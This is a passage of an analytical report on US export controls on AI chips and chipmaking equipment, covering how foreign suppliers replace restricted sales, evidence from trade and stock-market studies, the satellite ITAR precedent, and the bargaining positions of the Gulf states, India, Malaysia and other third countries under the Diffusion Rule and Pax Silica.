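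The two kinds of control also have opposite effects on Huawei. Restricting AI chips gives it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, but restricting machines and memory limits how many of those customers it can supply. Blocking chips while letting the machines through would be the worst combination for Washington. Blocking the machines and selling some chips, as the United States has done since January 2026, should in theory weaken demand for Huawei's products. But CSIS reports that Beijing is encouraging Chinese companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and is considering a cap on imports, which would protect Huawei's customer base even if Washington lifted the chip controls completely.

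## Who takes the sales when one country restricts alone?

A Chinese factory that loses an American supplier may turn to a supplier in China or a third country. If neither can help, the factory goes without, as the US government intends. US regulations have long included a test of "foreign availability", which is whether suppliers abroad can offer products of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make an American control ineffective. Backfilling means that these suppliers actually replace the American products.

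Let s be the restricting country's share of what the target buys, and b the fraction of those lost purchases that other suppliers replace. Measured as shares of the target's original purchases:

sales the restricting country loses = s

goods the target loses = s × (1 − b)

Suppose the restricting country supplied 50% of the target's purchases (s) and other suppliers replace 80% of what it withholds (b). The restricting country loses all of those sales, but the target ends up only 10% short of what it used to buy. The restricting country therefore gives up five dollars of sales for every dollar of goods it denies the target.

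Suppose allies supplied another 35% of the target's purchases, and neutral countries and the target's own firms supplied the last 15%. If the allies join the restrictions, s rises to 85%. The remaining suppliers are small and might replace only a tenth of the lost supply.

| Invented example | One country acts alone | Allies join |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supply restricted (s) | 50% | 85% |
| Fraction replaced (b) | 80% | 10% |
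| Target's shortfall | 10% | 76.5% |
| First country's sales, before and after | 50 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| Allies' sales, before and after | 35 → 70 | 35 → 0 |

The first country loses the same amount whether or not its allies join, but the control is nearly eight times as effective if they do. The allies would give up 35 by joining at the start, but 70 if they joined after taking most of the first country's customers. Acting first may encourage hesitant allies, as Casey suggested, but it also gives them more to lose by following.

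Rivals replace few of the lost sales when they lack the technology or spare capacity, or when they depend on the restricting country's parts and machines and so have to obey its law. All three conditions apply to the best AI chips. No company outside the United States sells a comparable chip in large numbers except Huawei, which can't make enough of them. Replacement is much easier for an etching machine that Tokyo Electron also makes, and it gets easier with time because rivals can build factories.

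The formula counts a worse or more expensive substitute as a full replacement, so it can understate the harm to the target. It also leaves out sales to other customers, so it can overstate the harm to the restricting country. Nvidia, for example, has more orders than it can fill and probably sells to others much of what it can't send to China.

### What happened to trade after the US rules

The broadest test is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), by economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, wafers and equipment from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, from January 2017 to August 2024. The study covers four rounds of US rules that applied to every buyer in China: June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and October 2023 (in effect from that November). Only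 the last two rounds covered equipment.

Bonnet and colleagues used a control group, as Liu and colleagues did for the 2007 rule, but made two comparisons at once. Roughly:

effect = (change in controlled goods sent to China, relative to the same goods sent elsewhere) − (change in uncontrolled chip-related goods sent to China, relative to the same goods sent elsewhere)

The first bracket removes worldwide swings in demand for a product. Subtracting the second removes anything that affected all of China's chip-related imports alike.

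| Exporter | Equipment sent to China | Chips sent to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change | −22% |
| EU | +139% | No significant change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| South Korea | No significant change | No significant change |
| Malaysia | No significant change | No significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

The falls in American and Japanese chip exports are only weakly statistically significant. The six exporters other than the United States sent 66% more equipment on average, worth about $11.45 billion a year. The effect was small at first and grew after about eight months. It was larger after the 2023 rules (74%) than after the 2022 ones (28%).

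Most of this is probably not backfilling, because American equipment exports did not fall significantly, so there was no clear American loss for anyone to replace. The biggest European product is ASML's lithography machines, which have no American competitor, so a Chinese factory that bought an extra one in 2023 was not replacing an American machine. It was more likely buying before the Dutch rules took effect, and Bonnet and colleagues give fear of future controls as one explanation.

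Some of the increase may have had little to do with American policy. China was building many new chip factories, which would have needed more of the equipment that BIS chose to control. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the effect fell from 66% to 37%. That is still large, but the drop shows that the result depends on how much Chinese factories would have bought anyway.

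The study also covers a short period. Its data stop in August 2024, or earlier for some exporters (December 2023 for South Korea, March 2024 for Singapore). If Chinese factories were stocking up, their purchases should have fallen later, but the study can't show whether they did.

Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that the controls reduced the amount of equipment China could buy in those years. China's equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. A later version of the study, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (2026), concludes that unilateral controls "may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them". That conclusion fits the value of the trade, but it applies less well to what the machines could do, because China still could not buy EUV machines at any price.

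The 22% fall in American chip exports looks small for a policy meant to cut China off from the best chips. By the study's own conversion, it is what an export tax of about 4% would cause:

equivalent tax = fall in exports ÷ sensitivity of trade to price = 21.6% ÷ 5 ≈ 4.3%

But the product categories are broad. Most of the processors in them are ordinary ones that the rules don't cover, so even a complete ban on AI chips would show up as a modest fall. Nvidia's chips are also made mainly in Taiwan, so many of its lost sales would appear as a fall in Taiwanese exports, if they appear at all.

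Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment to China fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties to American chip companies and to the foreign direct product rule.

Russia gives some idea of what happens when most suppliers restrict together. The same six exporters' sales of the controlled products to Russia fell by about 93% for chips and 99% for equipment, while their equipment sales to China rose sharply. The fall can't be attributed to the American chip rules alone, because Western countries imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine at about the same time. The figures also leave out whatever China sold to Russia, so the shortage there was smaller than they suggest. But the contrast is roughly what the formula predicts when s is high and b is low.

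### Why Korean chip sales fell

Kim and Cho (2024) found in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* that Korean exports of controlled semiconductors to China and Hong Kong fell by 13.7% after October 2022. For memory chips the fall was 32%, even though South Korean firms compete with American ones in that market. The rules of 2020 and 2023 had no significant effect on the total. The study used Korean customs data from January 2018 to March 2024, in much finer product categories than the European study.

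Korean firms sent China about as many memory chips as before, but at prices 35% lower. Kim and Cho suggest that exporters switched to less advanced memory to avoid the controls. This is possible, but BIS did not restrict high-bandwidth memory as such until December 2024. A simpler explanation for part of the price drop is that Chinese companies that can't get processors for AI servers don't need the expensive memory that goes with them.

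Kim and Cho compared Korean sales to China with sales of the same products to other countries, so part of the price fall they found may reflect higher prices elsewhere rather than lower prices in China. In 2023, companies building AI servers outside China began buying large amounts of expensive Korean memory, which would have raised average prices in those other countries.

The Korean and European results can both be right because they mostly concern different goods. A Japanese etching machine is a substitute for an American one, so a ban on the American machine helps the Japanese maker. Memory is a complement to processors, so a customer who can't buy processors has less use for memory. A restriction can therefore hurt a third country's firms even when nobody restricts their product.

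The two studies' results for Korean chips are also compatible. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant change, but their estimate is consistent with anything from a 21% fall to a 74% rise, a range that includes the Korean figure of −13.7%. They also found that chip exports from third countries in general rose slightly at first but were down by about a third after nine or ten months.

### American companies that ship from elsewhere

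Customs statistics record where a machine was shipped from, which may be a poor guide to who sold it. CSIS compared the equipment sales of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in China with total US equipment exports to China. In 2016 the companies' sales were 1.1 times US exports, so nearly everything they sold in China came from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so about two-thirds of what they sold there was shipped from other countries.

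KLA and Applied Materials have been expanding their factories in Singapore, and Lam's largest plant is in Malaysia. When BIS issued a new rule in 2020, KLA's chief executive told investors he understood it to affect the machines KLA made in California. The company also had factories in Singapore and Israel. BIS has since made it harder for companies to avoid its controls by making machines abroad, through limits on US persons and a broader foreign direct product rule.

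Some of Singapore's 94% increase in equipment exports may therefore be American companies' own sales. The United States lost factory work, while American shareholders kept much of the revenue. Losing factory work calls for a different remedy than losing sales to foreign competitors. Allied controls would stop a Japanese company from taking Lam's customers but would not bring Lam's production back from Malaysia.

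All the big toolmakers did well in China for most of this period. The three American companies' sales grew faster there than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, according to CSIS (the 2024 figures are estimates). ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of testing equipment, also grew faster in China than elsewhere. Chinese factories were buying from all these companies, and the controls probably encouraged them to, because each new round made people expect another. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers would soon buy less, since they were struggling to absorb what they had already bought.

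CSIS also argues that the advanced machines China couldn't buy went to factories in other countries. ASML's finance chief has said that the company plans around the number of wafers the world needs, not around any one country. If that holds, a ban on sales to China moves demand for the best machines to other countries, and the restricting countries eventually recover part of the lost sales.

Even weak controls can do harm. American and foreign toolmakers have told CSIS that Chinese customers now ask them to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of the supply chain. Those customers are preparing for stricter rules, and will probably keep doing so even if the rules don't change.

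### What American suppliers lost

The toolmakers' record sales are hard to square with the best-known estimate of what export controls cost American business. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the loss at $130 billion in stock-market value. They looked at American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had added to the Entity List or to two similar lists. By the twentieth trading day after an announcement, the suppliers' shares were on average 2.5% lower than general market movements would predict. That was $857 million per company, and there were 156 companies:

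$857 million × 156 ≈ $134 billion

The fall in share prices reflects investors' guesses about future profits, which could be wrong, but Crosignani and colleagues found that the companies' business also suffered. Compared with similar firms whose Chinese customers were not on the lists, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Banks also lent to them on worse terms. Their capital investment did not fall significantly. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), a summary by the same researchers, interprets this as a sign that the controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term prospects.

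The suppliers also gave up more business than the law required, probably to avoid the risk of breaking it, as exporters had after the 2007 rule. They became 50% to 75% more likely to drop Chinese customers not on any list, and formed at least 60% fewer new relationships in China. In the formula, the restricting country then loses more than s.

In the three years after a listing, the affected suppliers did not replace the customers they had lost in China with new ones in the United States or allied countries. Meanwhile, non-American companies that already sold to the listed Chinese firms increased their revenue. This is the clearest evidence of backfilling in any of these studies because it covers the specific customers that American companies had to give up.

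It is less clear how far this applies to AI chips. Most of the affected suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, and the stock-market events, from 2010 to 2022, largely predate the chip rules. The data also count customers rather than orders, so a supplier that lost Huawei and sold twice as much to Dell would appear to have found no replacement. And the 8.6% fall in revenue is surprisingly large, given that only 9.4% of the average affected supplier's customers were Chinese. Either those customers were unusually big or some of the suppliers had other problems.

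*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal 2026) found similar evidence in the limits the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. The affected American firms also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The study also found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now face costs of this kind.

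### Does lost revenue mean less research?

The usual long-term warning is that lost sales eventually lead to lost technology. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) bases this on the industry's high fixed costs. A company has to spend heavily on design before it sells any chips, so each lost customer raises the average cost per chip. If a design costs $1 billion and each chip costs $1,000 to make (invented figures), the average cost is $2,000 for a million chips but $3,000 for half a million.

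ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants chip export controls kept to a minimum, has since tried to quantify the risk. Its *Decoupling Risks* models what would happen if American chip companies lost the whole Chinese market. In 2024, these companies supplied 50.7% of the chips China bought, worth about $77 billion.

| Share of Chinese revenue lost | US firms' loss | Mainland Chinese firms' gain | South Korean firms' gain |
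|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Entity List only) | $7.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | $4.5 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 100% (full decoupling) | $76.7 billion | $9.1 billion | $20.6 billion |

American chip companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on research. ITIF assumes that this share would stay the same, so full decoupling would cut research spending by about $14 billion a year. It would also eliminate more than 80,000 industry jobs. Five years later, American firms would have 38% of the world market instead of 48%.

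The model assumes that rivals replace every lost American sale, in proportion to their present share of the world market. In the formula, b is 100%, so China loses nothing and the model can show costs but no benefits. It also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, which in reality stops Taiwanese and Korean factories from supplying China with the most advanced chips. In the model, South Korea gains most, mainly in memory, whereas the actual controls seem to have reduced the value of Korean memory sales to China.

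ITIF says that full decoupling is hypothetical and that the real controls are much narrower. The $77 billion is best read as how much American firms could lose if the dispute escalated, including through Chinese retaliation. It isn't an estimate of what the AI chip controls have cost.

So far the predicted fall in research hasn't happened. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Those that said the October 2022 rules affected them spent 68% more on research in the two years after the rules than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. After the Huawei listing of 2019, research spending rose by about 30% in both groups, and patent filings rose faster at the affected companies (21% against 12%).

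CSIS suggests the AI boom as a likely explanation, so the result does not show that the controls helped. The 2022 rules hit companies that sold AI chips and the equipment to make them, and these companies gained most from the boom. The choice of companies also makes the result look better, because all 30 were in a leading stock index in September 2024, and a company that the controls had badly damaged might have dropped out by then.

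The study does show that a company can lose some Chinese sales and still have enough money for research when demand elsewhere is booming. ITIF's argument would be stronger in a slump, when a chipmaker has idle capacity and no one else to sell to. Chip stocks fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but AI chips were still in short supply, so the argument has not yet been tested under those conditions.

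The two sides disagree mainly about which harms matter. In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS, Macchiavelli draws on the New York Fed study he co-wrote to argue that controls damage the firms whose technology they are supposed to protect. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accept that American companies lose sales, but reply that the more serious danger is that foreign competitors undercut the controls, so that China catches up anyway and then displaces American products around the world. That is a good argument for restricting together with allies but a much weaker one for restricting alone, which gives foreign competitors the opening to undercut the controls.

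### The satellite precedent

The United States has restricted exports alone before, with communications satellites. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate why. Many in Congress believed that the engineers' help had enabled China to improve its missiles. Congress responded by classing commercial communications satellites as munitions from March 1999, which moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

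The change affected far more than sales to China, because under ITAR even a minor American component could bring a whole foreign satellite under US export controls. A European manufacturer that used one needed US permission to sell the satellite to anyone abroad, or even to discuss some technical details with the customer, and it could not send the satellite to China for launch.

The European company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, began to build satellites without ITAR-controlled parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free". Under the American rule, no American company could legally offer a matching product. Over the following decade, Chinese rockets launched several of Alcatel's ITAR-free satellites for operators in China, Indonesia and Europe.

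Estimates differ on how much the American industry lost. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, said the US share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Industry figures show a smaller fall in the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue, from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% a decade later.

The export figures start four years before the rule did, so they include losses that ITAR can't have caused. Only about 20 large commercial satellites are ordered in a typical year, so each contract is worth five percentage points of market share, and an unlucky year can look like a collapse. Demand also fell after the telecoms crash of 2001, while European manufacturers were improving. American firms very probably lost business because of ITAR, since foreign customers complained about it openly and competitors advertised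 that their satellites weren't subject to it, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from the other causes.

The European replacement for American parts was also incomplete. Thales Alenia Space, a large European company, had made independence from American parts a selling point of its "ITAR-free" satellites. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included unlicensed exports of radiation-resistant parts, some of which had ended up in those satellites. Thales Alenia Space said that its supplier had misinformed it, and the product line ended.

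A law signed in January 2013 gave the president back the power to classify satellites. In November 2014 most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's list. A foreign satellite with a limited share of American parts could again go to most destinations without an American licence. The ban on China stayed, and it applied even to satellites with small amounts of American content.

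The reform separated two policies that the 1999 rule had combined. Keeping American satellites away from China had a military purpose, and American firms lost only their Chinese customers. Requiring munitions licences for sales to France or Canada did little for security and gave buyers in friendly countries a reason to avoid American parts. The present chip controls are mostly better designed, since a German company can still buy H200s without a licence. The new licence requirements for Malaysia, Brazil and other third countries are closer to the 1999 rule, as is the MATCH Act provision that could bring a Dutch machine under American control because of a single chip.

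## Do countries between the two blocs gain bargaining power?

US export controls can bring a third country a lot of business without giving it more power to win concessions from Washington. Malaysia attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment between 2021 and November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), partly because Chinese companies wanted to rent chips there that they could not import. When BIS announced in November that sending advanced chips to Malaysia would require a licence, the Malaysian trade minister told operators to comply.

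Buying Nvidia's chips can reduce a country's bargaining power, because once it has dozens of buildings designed for them, it has more to lose if the supply stops.

### Two theories of who gains

In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a few hubs handle most of the traffic in global networks. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. After 2001, American officials searched its records for terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

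AI chips fit this theory well. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC makes them, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington authority over both companies. Refusing a licence acts as a chokepoint by cutting a buyer off from the chips. Audits, customer checks and location tracking let American officials monitor who buys the chips and where they go.

The opposing theory starts from the premise that an embargo fails if enough other countries sell, pass on or rent out the forbidden goods, so any country that could do this is worth courting. A country that could raise *b*, the fraction of lost purchases that others replace in the earlier formula, can ask for something in return for not doing so. The tighter the restriction, the more a Chinese buyer will pay for a way around it, and the more Washington gains by closing that route.

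Both theories can be right, about different countries. A country should gain leverage if it has something both sides want, has another supplier to turn to, and could really switch. The second and third conditions limit how much Washington can demand:

harshest terms a country will accept = value to it of American chips − value of its best alternative

If American chips are worth 100 to a country and the Chinese chips it could get are worth 20, it will accept conditions on the American chips that reduce their value to it by up to 80. If the Chinese offer improves to 70, it will accept a reduction of only 30.

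China's offer is currently poor, mainly because it has so few chips to sell. Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and Chinese companies want everything Huawei can make. Bhandari (2026) observes in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary for Carnegie India, that Chinese AI companies are passing up markets such as India to meet demand at home, because US controls have left them short of chips and chipmaking machines.

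The controls on chipmaking equipment have the side effect of helping Washington by keeping Huawei's output small, which deprives third countries of an alternative to US chips. Large sales of Nvidia's H200s to China could free some of Huawei's chips for export, but sales so far have been too small to make a difference.

A country without another supplier can still gain leverage by offering the help of its police and customs officers. BIS has very few people in South-East Asia and depends on local governments to open warehouses and check shipping papers. But a government that withheld this help would appear complicit in smuggling.

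### The three tiers

The Biden administration tried to set terms for all these countries at once with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains how the rule works.

| Tier | Members | Terms for the best AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 favoured partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit, though buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips on |
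| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore and the UAE | Licences likely up to a national limit, and unlikely after that |
| Third | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

Every country in the second tier had the same national limit for 2025 to 2027, which was 790 million in total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s. India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had the same allowance as Malta. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could get up to twice as much, so countries could see in advance that cooperating would get them at most about 50,000 more H100s.

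Two exceptions loosened the national limit. A single buyer could import chips equivalent to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Approved companies from first-tier countries could also build their own data centres in second-tier countries, with up to 7% of their computing power in any one country. A company with the equivalent of two million H100s could therefore place the equivalent of 140,000 in one country, nearly three times that country's limit.

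Under the Diffusion Rule, second-tier countries such as Malaysia and India could have hosted a large number of chips, provided that an American company owned them. The host would have gained construction work, taxes and perhaps faster service for local customers. These gains could have come with very little leverage, because the American company, and behind it the US government, would have decided who used the chips.

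ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* made the main objection in the spring of 2025, before the rule was due to apply. It counted 120 countries that faced a cap, including close partners such as Israel, India and Singapore, and warned that the caps would isolate American firms and give Chinese competitors an opening. ITIF supported some controls, and praised the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

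The rule's supporters replied that China had almost no AI chips to spare, so a country annoyed with Washington would have no other supplier. They also thought that without limits, Chinese companies would end up using chips sold to second-tier countries, either by getting them from smugglers or by renting them from data centres.

The evidence so far favors the supporters on both points. Huawei still can't meet demand in China, and Megaspeed is roughly the kind of case they had in mind. But ITIF's worry was partly about the longer run. When a country chooses its first large AI system, it also chooses the software and trains its engineers on it. A country that felt slighted in 2025 might prefer Huawei in 2030, when Huawei could have chips to export. The rule never took effect, so nobody can check whether it would have pushed countries toward Huawei.

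The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Trump landed in Riyadh that day to make deals with individual Gulf states, and the administration probably acted partly because a published limit of 50,000 H100s would have left him little to offer.

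This changed which countries could bargain. Under the tiers, all second-tier countries faced the same terms, so a poor one could claim the same allowance as a rich one. Country-by-country deals favour governments with a lot to offer the American president in office.

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, cheap energy and governments that can approve a power station quickly. American AI companies need capital and are short of electricity. Since October 2023, exports of advanced AI chips to both countries have required US licences, so both governments have also had something specific to request from Washington.

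The UAE had begun making concessions before it reached a chip agreement with the United States. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The preliminary agreement of May 2025 reportedly allowed the country to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. It also covered a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough for about 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips at two kilowatts each.

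Half a million B200s have a combined score of about 18 billion, roughly 23 times the limit the Diffusion Rule would have set for the UAE over three years. G42's fifth alone is more than four times that limit.

In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States. Its new state-backed AI company, Humain, ordered 18,000 Nvidia chips, the first of several hundred thousand, and has reportedly agreed not to buy from Huawei. Pledges this large are hard to check and probably include money the Gulf states would have invested in America anyway.

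The chips arrived much more slowly than the announcements suggested. It was November 2025 before the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, about a third of what G42 had reportedly been promised for a single year. Because Washington controlled the timing, it could press for the promised investment before approving the next batch.

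China could have offered the Gulf states little as an alternative when they won these terms. In 2025 Huawei was reportedly offering customers in the region a few thousand of its older chips. But the prospect of the Gulf states turning to China could still give them bargaining power if US officials believed it, or found it convenient to believe. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued publicly that refusing them would push them towards China. American chip and cloud companies wanted the sales, and the danger of losing the Gulf to Huawei was a good argument for approving them.

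Energy and capital explain this bargaining power better than the option of buying from Huawei does, because the United States wanted them for their own sake. This suggests that a country can bargain without a credible alternative supplier if it has something the United States wants enough.

Washington can still do more damage to this arrangement than Abu Dhabi can. It can refuse new chips, and because chips fall well behind the best within a few years, the UAE needs permission again for each generation. The UAE could hold back investment or make life difficult for American companies with servers there, but it would then probably get no more chips. It has also weakened its position for the next negotiation by removing Huawei's equipment, which makes a threat to use Huawei less convincing. It may not have given up that option completely. Bhandari mentions concerns that the UAE is increasingly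 working with China on AI.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has replaced the tiers with a group of countries that promise to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) signed the group's *Pax Silica Declaration* in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE signed the following month, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) reports that the declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, and that 35 countries had signed a separate statement on wider access to AI.

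Pax Silica is based on a non-binding declaration with no embargo list, unlike CoCom, which had secret lists and vetoes. Signing it does not commit a country to Washington's view of export controls. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's accession in June as a step towards better coordination among trusted partners, but in November the EU's trade commissioner objected to controls "imposed" on allies.

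India hoped that joining Pax Silica would give it some protection from being treated as a suspect. It had been placed in the second tier of the Diffusion Rule and was missing from the original Pax Silica group, which caused some alarm in Delhi. The American ambassador said in January 2026 that India would be invited, and it signed in February, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari points out that the declaration promises trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and at the time had no licence requirement attached. The Diffusion Rule had treated India in nearly the opposite way.

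Washington dropped the tiers for every country, not only India, so the change does not show that India bargained successfully. India has a huge market, many engineers and a tradition of refusing to join either side, but its computing power comes from Nvidia and Google chips, so it could not have switched suppliers. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, and thinks that if it excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, it would do so in its own time, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

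India has conceded little in return. Its interim trade deal with the United States is unusually firm about rules of origin, which determine which country a product officially comes from and so make it harder to pass off Chinese goods as Indian. But this may not have been much of a sacrifice for a country that wants to be a trusted supplier.

The structure of Pax Silica limits what its members can gain from it. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* calls it a "hub-and-spoke model", in which the United States combines a common declaration with separate agreements with each partner, so that it can draw on each one's strengths. The model is flexible, as ORF America says, but it also means that members mostly bargain with Washington one at a time. A Gulf state with capital, a mineral producer and a maker of chipmaking equipment might get much better terms if they negotiated together.

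Countries that join Pax Silica can still refuse US requests. The Philippines joined in April 2026 and is planning a 4,000-acre industrial zone under the initiative. In May a Philippine official said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for its personnel, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, denied having sought immunity. Either way, the zone remains under Philippine law, and the Philippine government had leverage because it could withhold the land.

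The United States is offering modest sums. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it proposed spending up to $50 million on a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had provided. Even if the government provides the full amount, the fund will equal a quarter of 1% of what investors have put into Malaysian data centres since 2021. American aid to Western Europe when CoCom began was many times larger than the fund.

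The Panama project may matter more than its budget suggests. The system would compare shipping records, customs declarations and cargo lists to find suspicious loads, and let approved shippers through faster. In Farrell and Newman's terms, it would give officials a new place to watch trade. It would also reward firms for accepting monitoring, which would probably win support more easily than a licence requirement. Much would depend on who could see the data and how a wrongly suspected company could clear its name, and neither is settled.

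### South-East Asia and Brazil

On 15 November 2026 Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in signing a further Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco. The declaration set up five working groups, including one on technology security, and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported. The next day BIS announced that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would need a licence, even though Singapore had been a member of Pax Silica from the start.

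Washington used the chokepoint rather than making these countries an offer. The theory of courting would predict an offer, because the countries stood on the main routes by which restricted computing power reached China, which made their cooperation valuable. The governments' replies were mild. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported that Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws. A Thai vice-minister said that Thailand did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was asking its industry what the effects would be. None of the responses Ang collected included a threat to buy from China.

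Some of these governments had already been helping. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided the local office of a Megaspeed subsidiary, in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found empty server racks. Malaysia was checking with its customs service whether anyone had re-exported chips. These governments still received no exemption, and their help may even have counted against them, because each raid that found something added to the evidence that chips were going missing in their countries.

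Part of the explanation lies in Washington. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after it was accused of ignoring smuggling. It also notes that Trump was leaving that day for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and that he often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. If so, the five countries' terms depended on an American scandal and a negotiation in which they took no part.

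Malaysia had the most to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Banking executives told Teoh on 13 November, three days before the announcement, that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had already stopped (*Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity that data centres in the region had signed up for might never get built.

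That last estimate comes from one anonymous person and could well be too pessimistic. Some operators had reserved electricity far ahead of demand to lock in the price, so part of the lost capacity may never have had a customer. Data centres that serve social media and online shopping are less exposed. A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centres, said that capital had become "more selective" but had not left.

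The Malaysian government did what Washington wanted and went slightly further. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, three of them listed under Malaysia. One of the three, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for the country's data centres to be told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The ban on leasing them space goes further than the US listing, which mainly covers American goods.

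The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and would want to see the shipping papers before it accused anyone. Malaysia could not have resisted much more than this, because the United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit across all industries, compared with about 38 billion from China.

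Malaysia appeared to try Chinese chips in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 in place by 2026. American officials seized on the news, and her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry said the project was private. Three thousand Ascend chips could never have replaced the Nvidia chips in Johor, and the government's quick retreat over even that small number showed that it can't easily switch suppliers.

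The chip industry needs Malaysia, which by a common estimate does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing. If Malaysia closed those factories to American companies, some supply chains would suffer for months. But the companies could eventually move the work to other countries, while Malaysia would lose the jobs immediately. Being useful to both sides doesn't give a country much leverage if withdrawing would hurt it sooner and more than anyone else.

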